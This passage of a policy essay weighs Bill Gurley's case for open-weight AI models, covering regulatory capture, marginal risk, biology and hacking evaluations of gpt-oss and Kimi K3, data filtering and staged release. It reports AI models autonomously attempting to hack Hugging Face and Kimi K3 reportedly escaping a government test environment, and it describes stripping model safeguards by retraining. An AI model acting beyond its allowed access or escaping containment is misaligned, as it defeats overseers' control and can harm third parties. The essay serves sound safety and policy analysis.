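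A safety rule can address a real danger and still send customers to the closed companies. Gurley's argument is weakest where he treats the benefit to incumbents as a reason to doubt that the rule is needed, because incumbents would benefit whether or not it was needed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered the two questions separately in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible and also warned that restricting access may favor large AI companies.

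National security rules don't always help incumbents. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the order less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would more likely have chosen OpenAI's version, although a large company can more easily afford the testing than a small one.

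### What the speakers' interests prove

OpenAI and Anthropic would earn more if open models disappeared. That is a good reason to check their warnings carefully, but it does not make the warnings false.

Gurley's strongest evidence about motives comes from OpenAI. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, was explaining why the company no longer released its models openly when he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", since many companies wanted to do the same thing as OpenAI. This supports Gurley's suspicion that a leading company had commercial reasons for staying closed before it had pressing safety reasons. But Sutskever also expected that models would one day make it easy to cause a great deal of harm, and that the case against open release would then be obvious. His remark shows what mattered most to OpenAI in 2023, when models were much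 weaker, but not whether the danger he predicted has since arrived.

Gurley has interests of his own. "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen", he says in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026). By "this" he meant companies spreading their AI spending across more suppliers instead of relying on a single expensive one. Most of what venture capitalists own is not at the model layer. Uber, Elastic and Fireworks AI, all Benchmark investments, signed the July letter. Fireworks, which Benchmark backed early, makes money by hosting open models for other companies.

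Foundation Capital explained that cheaper models raise AI startups' gross margins, which makes venture firms' portfolios more valuable. Model costs have pushed many of these startups' margins down to 45%, leaving them 45 cents of every dollar of revenue for engineers and salespeople, compared with 80 cents for a startup with an 80% margin. Gurley has handed over his role at Benchmark, and the size of any stake he keeps is not public, so his personal gain may be small. But anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he has a financial interest would have to dismiss Gurley's reassurances for the same reason.

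A better test is whether people with nothing to sell reach the same conclusion, and some do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argued that the government should test every model, open or closed, for risks from cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and could make access to the American market depend on passing. This is close to Amodei's third request, but Just Security is a law and policy journal and sells no models.

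### Pretext or sincere belief

In May 2026 Gurley offered a second explanation of Anthropic's behavior that fits badly with the first. In the transcript of All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), he says he had never seen a company lead its field and speak so negatively about its own work. At first he assumed that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. But the warnings became so loud that he spent a month reading what the company and its staff had published, and he came away with what he called the "Dr. Frankenstein theory". He now thought Anthropic's people did not see themselves as writing software, and said "I think they're midwifing a deity here".

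His main evidence was *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay about what powerful AI could do for the world. Gurley quoted a passage in which AI systems run a capitalist economy and give humans resources according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. He took this to mean that Amodei wanted a machine to rule over people. But Amodei presents the arrangement as one of several possibilities and writes that all of them have problems. Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software* also attributes the phrase "computational reward function for humans" to Gurley, but in the transcript Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the hosts, says it.

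The essay is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic wants to build a god, but better evidence that the company's leaders expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful. That expectation weakens the capture argument. If the leaders really think they are building something that powerful, they mean what they say about the danger, and Gurley can no longer explain their warnings as a tactic for beating competitors.

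He said the second theory scared him more, which is reasonable. A company that uses safety as a pretext for profit will drop a demand that costs more than it earns, but a company that sincerely believes AI is dangerous, and that it is the most careful developer, has a reason to keep AI in a few hands even when doing so is unprofitable. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued similarly in the same conversation that people who believe they care most about safety will tend to see everyone else as reckless, and that rules to stop reckless developers will leave the careful ones in control.

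Amodei accepts part of this. According to Kahn, he agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He thinks open models only partly solve the problem, since they need computing too. He says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

If Gurley's second theory is right, he has more reason to want open models and less reason to dismiss Anthropic's warnings. A sincere company can still be wrong about the danger, but finding out whether it is requires evidence about what people can do with the models.

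## Misuse of open weights and what it means for his case

Gurley makes two safety arguments for open models in the P3 Institute essay. He writes that open source "will always produce superior, more secure code than a closed alternative", and that universities need open weights near the frontier to do real work on AI safety. He does not discuss whether someone could use a downloaded model to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

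He is right about research. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that some safety work, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. His claim about security is harder to defend because it comes from experience with ordinary software.

### Linus's Law

Gurley bases the security claim on Linus's Law, the programmer Eric Raymond's 1997 observation that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This means that if enough people look at code, someone will find each mistake. Gurley applies the law to operating systems, computer chips and self-driving cars, but about AI he says only that it "is not magically different".

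In software, someone reads the code and notices a mistake, someone writes a correction, and users install it. None of this works as well for weights, which nobody can read. Anyone can test an open model and report what it does badly, as the Open Source Initiative points out. These reports are valuable, but a tester who gets a dangerous answer cannot trace it to a faulty line. The developer has to train the model again, and the new version doesn't change the copies people already have.

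More testers would not solve the problem of deliberate misuse. A software patch protects the person who installs it, as when a hospital updates Linux to close a hole that a thief could have used. But a safeguard in an AI model protects other people from whoever is running the model, so someone planning an attack will keep the old copy or strip the safeguard out.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that each part of an AI system has its own degree of openness, with its own trade-offs. Gurley's claim is easier to judge one part at a time. The programs that load and run a model are ordinary code, so Lambert and Xu (2026) reasonably apply Linus's Law to them in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. The law could also help with training data if developers published it, because readers could find dangerous documents, but it helps little with the weights themselves.

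### What a release adds to the danger

A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model or monitor how people use it. AISI explains that the developer also permanently loses the chance to improve the safeguards when someone gets around them. People can even remove the safeguards by training the model further.

The inability to recall released weights matters only if the release adds to the harm people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging open models by this standard in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found too little research to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view,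 advising the government to monitor open models for growing risks but not to restrict them yet.

Marginal risk works differently for biological weapons and for hacking. An open model adds to the biological danger if it helps an untrained person complete a step they couldn't have completed with textbooks, search engines and closed models. Very few people would try, but one successful attack could kill a great many. Defenders gain relatively little from having the same model, since vaccines take months to develop and distribute.

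Hackers, by contrast, already have good tools, and one more attack usually does limited damage. Defenders can also run the model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds. An open model could therefore make computers safer overall if defenders use it sooner and more widely than attackers do.

### Two studies of biological risk

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers played the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Afterward, the model almost never refused such requests, and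 it kept its general abilities.

The altered model still scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the biology tests, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model answered written questions well, but it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

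SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, got similar results. In its tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The researchers had not given the competing models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed this work and agreed that the altered model fell short of High capability, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

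This was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weaker evidence about today's models. When OpenAI ran the study, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Open models have since passed gpt-oss in general ability. General scores can't replace a biology test, so a developer releasing a model now would need to run that test again.

Marginal risk also has a flaw as a rule for every developer. If each new open model scores only three points higher than the best earlier one on a test of dangerous knowledge, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the score rises by 30 points over ten releases. Someone also has to track the total increase.

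A developer might instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) rechecked some of them. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

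The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about those topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying this information with retraining. Their models were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger model might infer some of what was missing from its training data. OpenAI had also filtered some biological data from gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues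 found no clear effect on its biology scores, which suggests that light filtering is not enough.

Filtering training data is a promising way to reduce biological risk without stopping open releases, though it is unlikely to reduce the risk of hacking as much. A developer can leave certain parts of virology out of the training data for a model that writes software, but the model has to learn from code, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one.

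### Kimi K3 and hacking

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. They published the results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, scored 24%. In the most serious kind of attack, the model runs code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

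The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Out of 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable closed model did so in seven of ten. The evaluators gave the models initial access to the network, and nobody was defending it. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

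The gap in ability between Kimi K3 and the American models makes the open model look safer than it is. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. A criminal would therefore choose between a weaker model that complies and a stronger one that may refuse and whose developer may be monitoring its use.

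Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can also use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything as good. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

That time may already be running out for the most recent jump in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen. If open models followed with the same lag as before, they would have caught up between August and November. AISI warns that its results cannot predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. But Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*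 (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the model's strengths. Attackers can probably now download a better model than the one the two governments tested.

### Defenders, accidents and bans

In the July open letter that Microsoft published, the signers concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, but reply that defenders need comparable models and that closed models fail too. An incident that month supports both points. OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with real effort and the help of open-weight models. But Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls it a hack of Hugging Face, so it is unclear how far the models got.

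Defenders have good reasons to want models they control. A closed model's safeguards may block a request to analyze an attack because it resembles a request to carry one out. A company under attack may not want to send its private records to an outside supplier. Foreign defenders also have to worry about American policy, and they could do nothing when the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos 5 in June. Any of these points would have given Gurley a stronger argument than Linus's Law.

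The incident shows that keeping the weights private does not prevent serious accidents, but it is less useful as evidence that closed models are as dangerous as open ones. OpenAI could stop its own models and find out what had gone wrong, whereas nobody may be able to trace or stop an attacker who is running a downloaded model. Open models have accidents too. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to an American security firm, Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment, after similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

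Gurley's side has a stronger argument against bans. Mozilla's technology chief argues in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. Most developers releasing open models near the frontier are beyond the US government's reach, and an American ban would not remove the roughly two million open models already on Hugging Face.

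This is a good argument against banning a model after its release, and Amodei accepts much of it. It is also a good argument for caution before release, because if no government can remove a dangerous model once people have copied it, the only useful time to find the danger is before the developer publishes the weights.

### Testing and staged release

A staged release would give evaluators that time. The developer first offers the model as a paid service, which it can monitor or withdraw, and publishes the weights later if the tests go well. Moonshot already does something similar for its own reasons. It launched Kimi K3 as a service eleven days before the date it had set for releasing the weights, and waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

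Eleven days allowed a preliminary hacking test but not a thorough one. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and based their overall estimate on a single set of 41 tasks. A wait of a month or two would give testers more time to test the model on biology as well, and to test altered versions of it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Gurley would object that delay helps the incumbents, and it would help them a little. By Raschka's measure, another 30 days would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro 94 days behind the leading closed model, about as far as Kimi K3 was in July, instead of 64. Moonshot could have kept selling access meanwhile, but customers who wanted to run the model themselves would have had to wait.

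The tests can be cheap. A single run of AISI's simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs cost less than $1,000 with any of them. Repeating OpenAI's worst-case study would cost much more, because it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. Amazon or Moonshot could easily afford that, but a university could not. A rule that applied only to models near the frontier, with the government paying for the tests, would spare small developers most of the burden.

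The standard for passing would matter more than the cost. A fixed limit on dangerous knowledge would favor closed companies, which can rely on filters and monitoring. As models improved, those companies would gain more of the market, as Gurley predicts. If a regulator looked only at the marginal risk of each release, open developers could keep up, but the small increases in risk might add up to a disaster.

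Filtering could partly solve the problem, at least for biology. A developer of open models that could show its model lacked the dangerous knowledge, even after someone tried hard to retrain it, could pass a strict test and still compete on coding, customer service and most other work. For hacking, regulators could accept more risk because defenders benefit too, and could use the delay before release to get fixes out.

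Some developers already limit their open releases informally. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes an "unspoken consensus" that open models should stay behind the best closed ones, and objects to it. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5. This custom does open developers little harm while they are behind anyway, but one that caught up would have to withhold its best model and leave the most valuable customers to the incumbents.

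All of these measures work best if Chinese developers take part, but the United States cannot order them to. A testing rule that bound only American companies would slow Amazon, Meta and Reflection while Moonshot released models without restriction, and it would make Western companies less likely to produce the open models Gurley wants. Just Security's proposal to make testing a condition of access to the American market would put some pressure on Moonshot because it wants American customers. But Moonshot could give up those customers and publish the weights anyway, so protection from the most dangerous open models would also require an agreement with China.
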